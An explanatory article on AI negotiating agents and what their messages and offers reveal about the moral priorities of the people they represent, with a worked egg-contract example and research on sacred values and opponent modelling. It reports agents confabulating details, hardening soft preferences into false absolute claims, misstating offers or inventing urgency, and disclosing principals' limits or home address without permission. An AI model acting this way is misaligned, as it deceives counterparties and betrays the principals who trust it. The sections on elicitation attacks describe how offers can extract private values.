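# What an AI Negotiator Should Reveal About the Moral Priorities of the Person It Represents

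## Bargaining through an AI delegate

In delegated bargaining, a person or organisation has someone else negotiate a deal on its behalf, as when a lawyer settles a dispute for a client or an estate agent sells someone's house. Companies have begun to offer AI agents for this work. These agents are built on large language models and can write messages, make and answer offers, and close a deal with little or no supervision. An agent needs to know what matters to the person or organisation it represents, and its messages and the offers it makes or rejects reveal some of this to the other side. What matters is often money or time, but it can also be a moral commitment, such as a concern for farm animals, a religious rule about food or a belief in fair pay. People may have reasons for announcing such a commitment or keeping it private that are unrelated to getting a good price.

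The vocabulary comes mostly from economics and the law of agency. The *delegate* is an AI agent that negotiates for a person or organisation, the *principal*. The *counterparty* is the other side, whether a person, a firm or a firm's agent. The delegate's *mandate* consists of the principal's instructions and limits.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested language models as delegates in 1,764 simulated scenarios, including refund disputes and private sales. Each mandate set two thresholds. The delegate could accept offers above the upper one without asking the principal, had to refuse offers below the lower one, and had to consult the principal about offers in between. Nearly half of the mandates also forbade the delegate to mention a particular sensitive fact. In 30% of the scenarios, the principal tightened a limit partway through the talks, so a delegate still following its original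 instructions could sign a deal the principal no longer wanted.

An *issue* is a matter the deal has to settle, such as price or delivery date. Each party gives each issue a *weight*, which is the share of its total value that depends on that issue, so a party's weights add up to 1. The *no-deal value* is what a party gets if the talks fail, and so the least it should accept; Liu, like many economists, calls it the reservation value. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, use the standard formal model, which they trace to a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. In this model, each party has private information about its preferences, and a utility function gives the value of each possible outcome to that party. In their games, both sides get nothing if time runs out. Outside the laboratory, people usually have a fallback, and the no-deal value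 measures what it is worth to them.

### An egg contract

Suppose a food cooperative wants to buy eggs from a supplier, and each has sent an AI agent to negotiate the terms. The agents must settle three issues, each with two options. The two sides want opposite things on all three, but they do not care about the issues equally.

| | Cooperative prefers | Cooperative's weight | Supplier prefers | Supplier's weight |
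|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | low | 0.3 | high | 0.6 |
| Hen welfare | free-range hens | 0.5 | barn hens | 0.1 |
| Delivery | daily | 0.2 | weekly | 0.3 |
| No-deal value | | 0.4 | | 0.05 |

A package is a choice on all three issues at once, so there are eight possible packages. To score a package for one side, add up the weights of the issues that go its way. In symbols, the score is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃,

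where each *w* is a weight and each *x* is 1 if the party gets its preferred option on that issue and 0 if it does not.

Under a contract with a high price, free-range hens and daily delivery, the cooperative loses on price but gets its way on the other two issues, so it scores 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The supplier gets its way only on price and scores 0.6. Both should prefer this contract to no contract, since the cooperative scores 0.3 above its no-deal value and the supplier 0.55 above its own. The two scores are on separate scales, so 0.7 against 0.6 does not mean that the cooperative has done better than the supplier. A contract with a low price, barn hens and weekly delivery would give the cooperative only 0.3, which is below its no-deal value of 0.4. Its delegate should reject that contract, perhaps in favor of a second farm that sells eggs on middling terms.

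Adding up the weights also assumes that the value of one issue does not depend on how the others are settled. A cooperative whose members would gladly pay more for free-range eggs but would resent paying more for barn eggs does not quite fit the formula. But the simplification is common, and it makes the main difficulty easy to see. The supplier's agent has only its own column of the table, so it has to estimate how much the hens matter to the cooperative from the cooperative's messages and the pattern of its offers.

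### Delegates in real markets

Consumers already use delegates, mostly in small matters. Meta launched an agent called Muse in September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created one in its first month and a half, according to company figures in NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). Shopping is the most common use. One retired man in Houston had his agent call companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, which saved him about $500 a year. Other products bring several people's delegates together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents fill one group cart, and OpenAI's "dots", which give each member of a team their own agent.

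These products show how many people will hand a task to an agent, but they give little evidence about how well the agent bargains. The AI company Anthropic has run two experiments on this with real goods. In *Project Deal*, published in April 2026, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco each received a $100 budget. Each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, the company's model, what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. For a week in December 2025, the agents posted listings and haggled on the messaging platform Slack, and the employees could neither steer them nor approve deals. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. The employees exchanged goods according to only one of them, in which the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

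Two of the four markets mixed a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. The participants did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The survey did not cover what the agents had given away about their principals, but people who don't notice a worse price would probably also miss a careless remark.

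In the published exchanges, some agents carelessly revealed how much they could spend. One participant's agent, looking for a bicycle, announced in its opening post that it had up to $100, which was the principal's entire budget. Another offered $3 for a bag of ping-pong balls and told the seller in the same message that its instructions allowed anything under $5. A human buyer would normally keep such limits private. Revealing them may have done little harm here, since the traders were colleagues spending money their employer had given them, and Anthropic describes the project as a pilot with a self-selected group in a market that it had not made especially competitive. Both disclosures concerned money, but nothing in the way the agents worked would have stopped them from repeating a remark about religion or animal welfare from the same interview. The experiment does not show how often that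 would happen.

The second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), followed in September and looked more closely at how well the agents represented people. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report, puts the number of participants at 201. The participants' agents then traded with one another to find everyone a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's own. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books.

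Ten books make 45 pairs. An agent that ordered them at random would get about 22 or 23 right, and a 61% match means about 27. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation. That is reasonable, but the result is less reassuring in a delegate, which still got roughly two pairs in five the wrong way round. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants, and much less because of how they traded. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and half to make sure others also got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus brought about six times that gain.

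### A mistaken picture of the principal

A delegate that misreads its principal will pass the misreading on. The 61% figure does not apply directly to the egg contract, because taste in novels is not a moral priority and a cooperative with a written purchasing policy could brief its delegate far better than a five-minute chat allows. But the mechanism still applies, because it requires only that the delegate work from an imperfect estimate of the weights.

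Suppose the cooperative's delegate has two of its weights swapped, with 0.5 on price and 0.3 on hen welfare. It will then score a package of low price, barn hens and daily delivery at 0.7, and one of high price, free-range hens and daily delivery at 0.5. Under the cooperative's true weights, these scores are reversed. The delegate will push for cheap barn eggs and concede on hen welfare, and the supplier's agent, reading those offers correctly, will conclude that the customer cares mainly about price. The members may get a contract and a reputation they dislike, and they and the supplier may never find out that the reputation rests on a mistake.

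In Project Deal, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he had one, and anyone watching the purchase would have wrongly concluded that he was looking for a snowboard. Another agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, wrote that life had been busy since it moved into a new place. Anthropic describes such details as confabulated and suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. Paliskara and colleagues also saw agents make unsupported claims about other people in simulations where each user had a separate agent. Invented details can do more damage when they concern a principal's convictions, because a counterparty has few ways to check them.

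Exaggeration is subtler. Pan and colleagues call it "preference hardening" when an agent presents its user's soft preference to the counterparty as a fixed constraint. The cooperative's delegate would do this if it wrote that the members will never accept barn eggs. By the cooperative's own weights, they would accept barn eggs with a low price and daily delivery, since that package scores 0.5 and no deal scores 0.4. Such a claim may win a concession, but it also gives the supplier the false impression that the cooperative's strong preference is an absolute principle.

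The evidence is mixed on whether keeping the principal involved during the talks helps. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven games and eight models, with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult. Parties with a user earned 13.7% more on average. But the change was close to zero in the two games that most resemble the egg contract, in which the parties divide several kinds of goods that each values differently. Agents with users also committed faults against the other side, such as misstating earlier offers or inventing urgency, at roughly double the rate of agents without users. The user in this set-up could not see the messages between the two agents, so a principal had no direct way to notice if the delegate had misdescribed them to the other side.

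### Disclosure and leakage

A delegate can reveal information about its principal in two ways. *Disclosure* is information the delegate states on purpose. *Leakage* is information an observer can infer although no one chose to state it. An *observer* is anyone who sees the exchange and draws inferences from it, including the platform that hosts it. If the cooperative's delegate writes "our members care a great deal about the hens", it has disclosed a priority. If it never mentions the hens but gives way on price twice and turns down every package with barn eggs, it has leaked that priority.

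Revealing information counts as disclosure even if the principal did not permit it. One Muse user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a Facebook Marketplace buyer without asking him, which was both a disclosure and a breach of trust. In Liu's scenarios, 17 openly downloadable models told the counterparty the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. Liu counts a disclosure only when the figure appears in the same sentence as words that mark it as a limit, as in "the lowest we can accept is $425". An offer of $425 does not count, even if a shrewd counterparty might infer the limit from it, so these percentages exclude leakage through offers.

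Liu's estimate of the damage from disclosure depends on the agent having revealed a money limit. When a rule-based test agent added one sentence stating its limit, its share of the available gain fell from 0.70 to zero, because the scripted counterparty then offered exactly that amount and held to it. A weight on hen welfare gives the supplier no such figure to match. The supplier might still use it to charge more for what the cooperative wants most, but estimating that loss requires other evidence.

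Leakage can begin in the instructions, before the first offer. In *Agentic Interactions*, an experiment with a simulated marketplace, people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, which then bargained with each other. The results varied with the identity and personality of the people who wrote the instructions, often more than with the information or code that the agents shared. The experiment links traits to outcomes, and a counterparty would still have to infer the traits from the outcomes. But it suggests that a delegate can carry traces of its principal's character even when the principal says nothing about it.

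The distinction matters for control because a mandate can forbid the cooperative's delegate to mention the hens, and the cooperative can check the message log to see whether it obeyed. The supplier's agent could still draw conclusions from repeated refusals, and a delegate that accepted barn eggs to hide the priority would fail to get what it was sent for. The company that trains the model also influences how freely it talks, and the platform determines what each side can see. Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how agents should represent people, according to a Financial Times report that Colliander relays, and the duties of human representatives are one possible guide. The cooperative has to settle which facts about its values should reach the supplier, and whether that decision belongs to its members, to the delegate during a conversation, or to the companies that built the delegate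 and the marketplace.

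## What a moral priority is and how it differs from other preferences

A *moral priority* is a weight or a limit that a principal holds for moral, religious or political reasons. The cooperative in the egg contract places half of its total value on hen welfare. A restaurant that prefers the taste of free-range eggs might give hen welfare the same weight, and the two buyers would look identical in the formula. Their reasons differ, but a counterparty usually sees only the bargaining.

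### Weights, limits and concern for others

A moral priority can be an ordinary weight. With *p*, *h* and *d* for price, hens and delivery, each 1 or 0 as before, the cooperative's score is

*V* = 0.3*p* + 0.5*h* + 0.2*d*.

A weight implies a rate of exchange with money. Suppose the low price is 60 cents a dozen below the high one, and every cent matters equally. The cooperative then gives a 60-cent saving a weight of 0.3, so it would pay up to a dollar a dozen extra for free-range hens, which have a weight of 0.5.

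A limit has no such rate. A cooperative with a limit accepts a package only if

*h* = 1 and *V* ≥ 0.4,

where 0.4 is its no-deal value. No discount on barn eggs can make up for *h* = 0. In practice, weights and limits can be hard to tell apart. Of the eight possible packages, a cooperative with only the weight would accept five: the four with free-range hens, plus barn eggs with a low price and daily delivery. The limit rules out that last package and changes nothing else. If the rival farm improved its terms enough to raise the no-deal value to 0.55, the cooperative would accept the same three packages with or without the limit. The supplier could not tell from its acceptances whether the members had a strong preference or an absolute rule.

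Some limits apply to a principal's whole record of decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026), a paper on how an automated system could learn a person's values, describes a priority that scores 1 if every decision complies with it and 0 if even one does not. A cooperative that valued a perfect record in this way would strongly resist its first barn-egg contract. Once it had signed, this priority would give it no further reason to resist the next one.

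A principal may also care how the other side fares. In that case it maximizes

*U* = *V* + λ*S*,

where *S* is the supplier's score and λ is the strength of the concern. Because the two scores are on separate scales, λ also has to convert one into the other. Suppose the parties have settled on free-range hens and daily delivery. With a low price, the cooperative scores 1.0 and the supplier 0. With a high price, they score 0.7 and 0.6. At λ = 0.5 both contracts come to 1.0, and at any higher λ the cooperative would rather pay the farmer more. Estimating λ from someone's choices is a problem of its own.

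Hens do not negotiate, but members can care about them in the same way:

*U* = 0.3*p* + 0.2*d* + μ*H*,

where *H* measures how well the birds live and μ how much the members care. This is easy to confuse with a weight on *h*, which records only the kind of eggs the cooperative buys. Suppose the supplier has one free-range flock and can always sell all its eggs to someone else. The cooperative's order then makes no difference to any hen. Members who care only about the birds would have no reason to pay extra, while members who object to taking part in barn farming still would.

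### Values that people refuse to price

Many people react to an offer of money for a moral commitment as if the offer itself were wrong. When people say that a moral priority is not for sale, some psychologists call it a *sacred value* and others a *protected value*. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that comparing it with ordinary goods is an offense. These values need not be religious, and the paper's examples include racial equality and the libertarian belief in individual autonomy. Tetlock and colleagues add that the definition concerns what a community professes, and that people's choices may not live up to it.

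A *taboo trade-off* sets such a value against money. In one of their experiments, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs, such as equipment and salaries. On a seven-point scale, readers' outrage averaged 1.51 when the director quickly decided to save the boy, and 3.43 when he made the same decision after long thought. In another version, he had one liver and two sick boys, and readers were less angry when he thought for a long time before choosing. People apparently blamed the director for weighing a life against money at all, even when he did what they wanted. If a delegate asked how much cheaper barn eggs would be and then turned them down, people might blame its principal for the same reason, though less strongly.

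Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, presented taboo trade-offs to people involved in a real dispute: 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about, such as land, Jerusalem or the refugees' right to return. The researchers classed participants as absolutists if they rejected any such trade, however much it might benefit their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

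The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to judge one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version asked for a painful concession, such as Israel giving up 99% of the West Bank. The second added a benefit, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years, or a life free of violence. The third instead added a symbolic sacrifice by the other side. In one of the settlers' deals, for example, the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return. The basic deal already stated that Israel would take in no refugees, so giving up the claim had no practical effect.

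The added benefit softened opposition among people who opposed compromise without being absolutists, but it increased anger and support for violence among absolutists. The symbolic sacrifice had the opposite effect on absolutists, roughly halving the odds that the students among them would express intense anger and disgust, although it did not make people more confident that the deal would work.

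The absolutists reacted as if added money made a deal worse. If their value were a weight, the money should have made the deal more attractive, and if it were a strict limit, the money should have made no difference. But a gesture from the other side could move them, so the value was not infinite, as Ginges and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, discounted barn eggs might offend some of the cooperative's members more than barn eggs at full price. The findings may not apply to a food contract, though, because they concern a war over land and the participants were judging hypothetical deals.

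Actual bargaining may weaken such commitments. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) had 212 business students play either a logging company or a Native American tribe that held a forest sacred. Each pair had to agree on how many of four groves the company could cut, by what method, and how many educational facilities it would sponsor. Beforehand, about half the students wrote a passionate essay about the principles at stake, while the others only planned their approach. The students also learned their chances in court if the talks failed. Either both sides had a strong case, with a 25% risk of losing, or both had a weak one, with a 75% risk.

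When both sides had strong cases, 21% of the pairs who had focused on principles failed to agree, compared with 4% of the others. The pairs who had focused on principles also liked each other less and found each other less credible. When both sides had weak cases, none of these pairs failed to agree, compared with 8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tenbrunsel and colleagues call such issues "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people stand on principle when their case is strong enough to allow it.

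That conclusion is a little harsh on the tribe. With a weak case, the tribe had a 75% chance of losing all four groves at trial, an expected loss of three, so conceding one or two could serve the sacred value by protecting more forest. With a strong case, its expected loss at trial was only one. The students were also playing roles, and the tribe's score sheet already put a point value on the forest, at 800 points for each clear-cut grove. Because the two sides always had equally good alternatives, the experiment cannot show whose alternative mattered. But it does suggest that a refusal is better evidence of a real limit when the party refusing has no good alternative, since some declared limits are bluffs and others bend under pressure.

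### Cases that test the definition

Suppose a vegan's delegate is ordering food for a party and turns down every menu that contains eggs, whatever the discount. If the vegan objects to how people treat animals, avoiding eggs is a moral priority and probably a protected value. If the vegan is following a doctor's advice about cholesterol, the limit is just as strict and the delegate would make the same bids, but the reason has nothing to do with morality.

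The restaurant that buys free-range eggs for their taste has a weight but no moral priority. If barn eggs did just as well in a blind tasting, the restaurant would stop paying extra for free-range eggs, but the cooperative would not. A counterparty can rarely test this during a negotiation.

An engineer who refuses to work on weapons has a limit that no salary can override. Most observers would assume the reason is moral or political, such as religious pacifism or opposition to a particular war, and they would usually be right. But the engineer might instead be afraid of working at a site that an enemy could attack, which would not make the limit a moral priority. The refusal may also be a rule about what the engineer is willing to be part of rather than an attempt to reduce the number of weapons, since someone else will probably take the job.

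A clothing firm that avoids a supplier for fear of bad press is the hardest of these cases. Its managers may not care how the supplier treats workers, only that their customers do. By the definition, the firm then has a commercial preference that depends on other people's moral priorities, and it would lose that preference if the managers were sure no one would find out. But firms often have mixed motives. Two directors may vote for the same purchasing policy for different reasons, and there may then be no clear answer to whether the firm itself holds a moral priority.

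More bids of the same kind would not settle these questions. In the formulas, a buyer's bids depend on its weights, limits and no-deal value, not on the reasons behind them, so two buyers with the same numbers will keep making the same bids whatever their reasons.

Flanigan and Si prove a related result about moral priorities themselves. One of their examples is an egalitarian priority, which scores a way of making decisions by how the worst-off person does in the long run:

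*u* = the minimum over all persons *i* of (the average benefit to *i*).

Suppose the cooperative buys from two farms and wants neither to go without orders. The members cannot apply this priority to the next contract without knowing which farm got the last one. If a question leaves that out, the reasons for choosing each farm can cancel exactly. Flanigan and Si show that in such cases, no number of separate questions of this kind can distinguish the members from people with no egalitarian concern. A farm that sees only its own dealings with the cooperative would have similar difficulty detecting the priority, but a platform that hosts all of the cooperative's purchases could notice that the orders alternate.

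### Whether people have stable rates to reveal

Anyone who estimates a weight assumes that it is reasonably steady. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Moral Change or Noise?* with choices about kidney transplants. They analyzed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients, who differed in traits such as number of dependents, drinking habits and years of life they stood to gain. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study that gave people the same choices ten times over two weeks, also found that stability was related to how difficult people found a choice.

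Even someone whose weights stay the same will sometimes answer inconsistently, because a moment's inattention can tip the choice between two almost equally good options. But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed. Random slips alone would not produce that pattern. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others varied in no clear direction. Since all the participants were choosing between strangers and gave up nothing themselves, the percentages may not apply to someone weighing hen welfare against a grocery bill.

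Flanigan and Si offer another explanation for inconsistent answers, which they call *internal pluralism*. A person holds several priorities, each with its own authority, and may have no settled way of combining them. Their model keeps separate totals for the reasons on each side. Suppose the members must choose between expensive free-range eggs delivered weekly and cheap barn eggs delivered daily. Hen welfare adds 0.5 to one side, and price and delivery together add 0.5 to the other. A standard model subtracts one total from the other and gets zero, as it would for two brands of egg carton that nobody cares about. In their model, the members are indifferent about the cartons, because both totals are close to zero, but in conflict about the eggs, because both are high. If a questionnaire forces people in conflict to choose, they may answer arbitrarily, and the analyst will read the answer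 as a rate of exchange.

A simulation measured the effect of making people choose even when they are torn. Each simulated person had five priorities. When torn, some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favored the candidate most like themselves. The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but they usually leaned toward the right priorities. Decisions based on them lost, on average, only 0.5% to 2.6% of the typical gap in value between the best and worst options. The worst single decisions lost much more, 17% to 39% of the largest such gap.

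A rate can therefore be useful even if it is inexact, and probably even if it is unstable, as long as it does not drift too far. When the simulated people fell back on their most important priority, the estimate gave that priority an extra 0.13 of weight on average. A supplier that made the same mistake about the cooperative would estimate its weight on hen welfare as 0.63 instead of 0.5, and would still know what to charge extra for. The cooperative's own delegate needs to be more careful, because the rare bad decision might be about the contract it was sent to sign. It could let members answer that they are torn. In the simulations, this option also let the system learn people's weights from fewer questions.

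### Why moral exposure does a different kind of harm

If the supplier learns the most that the cooperative will pay, it can charge that amount. The cooperative may lose a lot, as in Liu's simulations, but only money and only on one contract. If the supplier learns the members' moral priorities, it can also learn what kind of people they are. The anthropologist Scott Atran wrote for Library of Social Science (2016) that sacred values "signal group identity". A delegate that refuses Saturday deliveries or any food containing pork may reveal its principal's religion without mentioning it.

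The trades a person finds offensive can also be a clue to their politics. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups about buying and selling things such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt a child. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly were. Liberals also objected more than conservatives did to paying for doctors and lawyers. The groups were small, with only 12 libertarians, but the link to politics was clear.

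A counterparty can use such clues to discriminate. An employer that learns an engineer's lowest acceptable salary will probably offer something close to it, but one that learns the engineer refuses weapons work may not make an offer at all, even for a job unrelated to weapons. The law protects some beliefs, but a rejected applicant may never find out that a belief was the reason. In the experiment with the campus groups, which did not test hiring, the students who were angriest about a trade also tended to want less contact with people who approved of it.

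Information about a person's moral priorities can also be useful in unrelated dealings. A landlord may learn something from a tenant's values, but little from the tenant's budget for eggs. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, studied eight prolific commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had the language model GPT-4o predict each commenter's verdicts on new situations, and scored the predictions on a scale where 100 is perfect. The model scored 72.2 with examples from random commenters, 75.0 with the person's own comments on unrelated situations, and 78.1 with the person's past comments that the researchers had selected for similar conflicts between values. The gain is modest, and each commenter had left well over 1,000 verdicts, far more than a counterparty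 would see in one negotiation. A platform that hosts years of someone's negotiations might have closer to that amount of information. The information may also stay accurate for a long time, since *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* describes sacred values as highly stable and difficult for other people to influence.

Someone who knows what a principal cares about can threaten to harm it. Suppose the supplier learns that the members care about the hens themselves, and says it will move the flock into cages if there is no contract. This threat might lower the members' no-deal value from 0.4 to 0.25. They would then accept barn eggs with a low price and weekly delivery, a package worth 0.3 that they would have rejected before. The students who played the tribe were in a similar position when a weak court case put the whole forest at risk.

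A counterparty can also threaten to publish the log of a negotiation. If a religious charity's supporters learn from the log that its delegate spent days working out what discount would justify breaking a religious rule, they may be angry even if the charity kept the rule. Readers were similarly angry with the hospital director who took a long time to decide.

An observer can do this kind of harm even when mistaken. The restaurant that likes the taste of free-range eggs could get a reputation for animal-rights activism, and the firm that fears bad press could be listed as a political boycotter. Either could lose some customers without finding out why.

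## How offers reveal what a principal values

A counterparty can discriminate or make threats based on a principal's moral priorities only if it has some idea what they are. A principal can keep quiet about them, but its delegate still has to make offers, and each offer suggests that the principal prefers some packages to others. Researchers use the term *opponent modelling* for estimating the other side's preferences from its bids and messages. In a survey of the field, *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) point out that these estimates can help both sides. A supplier that knows how much the hens matter can propose a contract that suits everyone, but it has also learned something about the members' morals.

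Negotiating programs give an observer more bids to learn from than people do. According to Baarslag and colleagues, two people may exchange only about ten bids, while two programs can exchange thousands in less than a minute. Agents that write messages to each other, like those in Project Deal, are probably closer to people in the number of bids they exchange.

### Counting what changes

The simplest methods, called frequency models, count how often each option appears. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) states that these models assume a party asks most often for the options it prefers and changes its bids least on the issues that matter most to it. Suppose the cooperative's delegate opens by asking for everything it wants and then works down its own ranking of the packages.

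| Bid | Price | Hens | Delivery | Score for the cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | free-range | daily | 1.0 |
| 2 | low | free-range | weekly | 0.8 |
| 3 | high | free-range | daily | 0.7 |
| 4 | high | free-range | weekly | 0.5 |

The supplier's agent cannot see the last column, but it can see that the delegate never changed its offer on the hens, and changed the price once and the delivery three times. To turn this into weights, it could give each issue one point, plus another each time the option stays the same from one bid to the next. The hens then have 4 points, price 3 and delivery 1. As shares of the total, these are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, while the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The numbers are so close partly by luck, but the order is right because a delegate that gives up as little as possible at each step will start with the issues that have the lowest weights.

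Other methods use the size of each concession. In one that Baarslag and colleagues describe, the estimated weight of an issue is 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of the possible range that the party has just given up. If a buyer raises its price by half the range and does not move on the hens, the estimates are 0.5 for price and 1 for hens, which the agent then scales to add up to 1.

Counting how often each issue changes between offers is misleading when a delegate repeats one offer many times while waiting for the other side to move, because every issue then looks equally fixed. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) uses a model by Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix that compares separate batches of offers, which gives a better idea of how a party's demands shift over time.

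These methods are crude, but good negotiating programs use them. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that used a frequency model and came second in a 2022 international competition, only 0.001 behind the winner in average score. This result is weak evidence that the agent's estimates were accurate, because it also came first in an unofficial rerun in which the agents had no learning mechanisms.

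### Updating beliefs after each choice

A frequency model produces an estimate but does not say how sure the supplier should be of it. Bayesian models do. The supplier starts with a list of possible types of buyer and a probability for each, and revises the probabilities after every choice it sees:

*P*(type | choice) = *P*(choice | type) × *P*(type) / *P*(choice),

where *P*(choice) is the sum of *P*(choice | type) × *P*(type) over all the types on the list.

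To use the formula, the supplier needs to know how likely each type is to make a given choice. A common assumption is the *softmax* rule, under which a party usually picks the package it scores higher but sometimes picks the other, especially if the scores are close:

*P*(A rather than B | type) = *e*^(*V*(A)/*τ*) / (*e*^(*V*(A)/*τ*) + *e*^(*V*(B)/*τ*)).

*V* is the score under that type's weights, and *τ*, the temperature, measures how erratic the party is. The party nearly always picks the better package when *τ* is close to zero, and picks almost at random when *τ* is very large.

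Suppose the supplier thinks the cooperative is equally likely to be one of two types. The ethical type has the weights in the egg contract, which are 0.3 on price, 0.5 on hen welfare and 0.2 on delivery. The thrifty type has weights of 0.6 on price, 0.2 on hen welfare and 0.2 on delivery. The supplier offers a choice between free-range eggs at the high price and barn eggs at the low price, both with weekly delivery, and the delegate picks the free-range eggs.

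| | Ethical type | Thrifty type |
|---|---|---|
| Score for free-range, high price | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score for barn, low price | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability of picking free-range at *τ* = 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Supplier's belief before the choice | 50% | 50% |
| After one free-range choice | 86% | 14% |
| After two | 97% | 3% |

The 86% comes from 0.73 × 0.5 / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5). For the second choice, the supplier repeats the calculation with 86% and 14% in place of the two 50% figures.

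So two choices can make the supplier almost certain, but only if its assumptions are right. If it had started by assuming that just 10% of its customers were ethical, its belief would be 41% after one choice and 81% after two. The effect of each choice also depends on the temperature. With *τ* = 1, one choice raises the belief from 50% to only 58%, while with *τ* = 0.05, one choice makes the supplier almost certain. The label "ethical" also describes only the weights, so the restaurant that likes the taste of free-range eggs could get it too.

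In most negotiations, the supplier sees a series of bids and not a series of choices between two packages. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, deal with this by assuming that the other side starts with its favorite package and gradually asks for less. In their model, a bid in round *t* should be worth about *u* = 1 − 0.05*t* to the party that makes it. Each candidate set of weights gives the bid a score, and candidates whose score is close to *u* gain probability:

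*P*(bid | weights) ∝ exp(−(*V*(bid) − *u*)² / 2*σ*²).

A small *σ* means that the observer is confident about how fast the other side is conceding.

Hindriks and Tykhonov treat every possible ranking of the issues as a candidate. Three issues have six possible rankings, each of which assigns the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in a different order. The opening bid shows which option the party prefers on each issue but not how the issues are weighted, because a package in which the party gets everything it wants scores 1 under every ranking. Ten issues have more than 3.6 million rankings, so they also offer a faster version that estimates each issue separately. Agents that used these methods generally reached better deals than agents that did not, but Hindriks and Tykhonov left comparing the estimated preferences with the true ones to later work.

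*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by extending the method to use what the parties say as well as what they offer. A language model turns each message into a simple signal, such as "this issue is important", and the observer multiplies the probability of the signal by the probability of the bid. The researchers tested the method on a simulated dispute over a sports facility, with six parties, five issues and 720 possible deals. The average squared error in the leading party's estimates of the others' scores was 159, compared with 189 for offers alone and 163 when a language model simply guessed the scores. In square-root terms, adding messages to offers reduced the typical error from about 13.7 points to 12.6, a modest improvement.

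The best method differed between parties, which the averages don't show and which may matter for moral priorities. For the environmental party, offers alone did worst, with an error of 324, and the language model's direct guesses did best, with 129. For the mayor, offers alone did best. One party in one scenario is not much evidence, but people who negotiate for a cause may reveal more in their arguments than in their bids.

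A general-purpose language model may not make good use of this kind of evidence. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), language models sold packages of car options to simulated buyers without knowing how much each buyer would pay. The models had up to five rounds and closed more than 99% of the deals. But the best model made an average profit of $6,749, barely more than the $6,572 from random pricing and less than half the $14,774 from a simple rule for making concessions. The models negotiated only over price, so they might have done better at spotting a moral priority. A counterparty could also save the negotiation log and run a Bayesian model on it later.

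### Choosing offers that expose a priority

The choice between free-range and barn eggs was informative because the two types of buyer disagree about it. If the supplier had instead asked whether the cooperative wanted daily or weekly delivery at the same price, both types would have picked daily with the same probability, and the supplier's belief would have stayed at 50%. In an *elicitation attack*, a counterparty chooses its offers or questions to make the other side reveal its preferences.

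Baarslag and colleagues describe a simple version, in which an agent takes the other side's latest bid, changes one issue and offers it back. If the cooperative has just asked for free-range eggs at a low price with daily delivery, the supplier can offer the same package with barn eggs. A refusal suggests that the cooperative cares a lot about the hens, although it shows only that this package was not good enough at this point in the talks.

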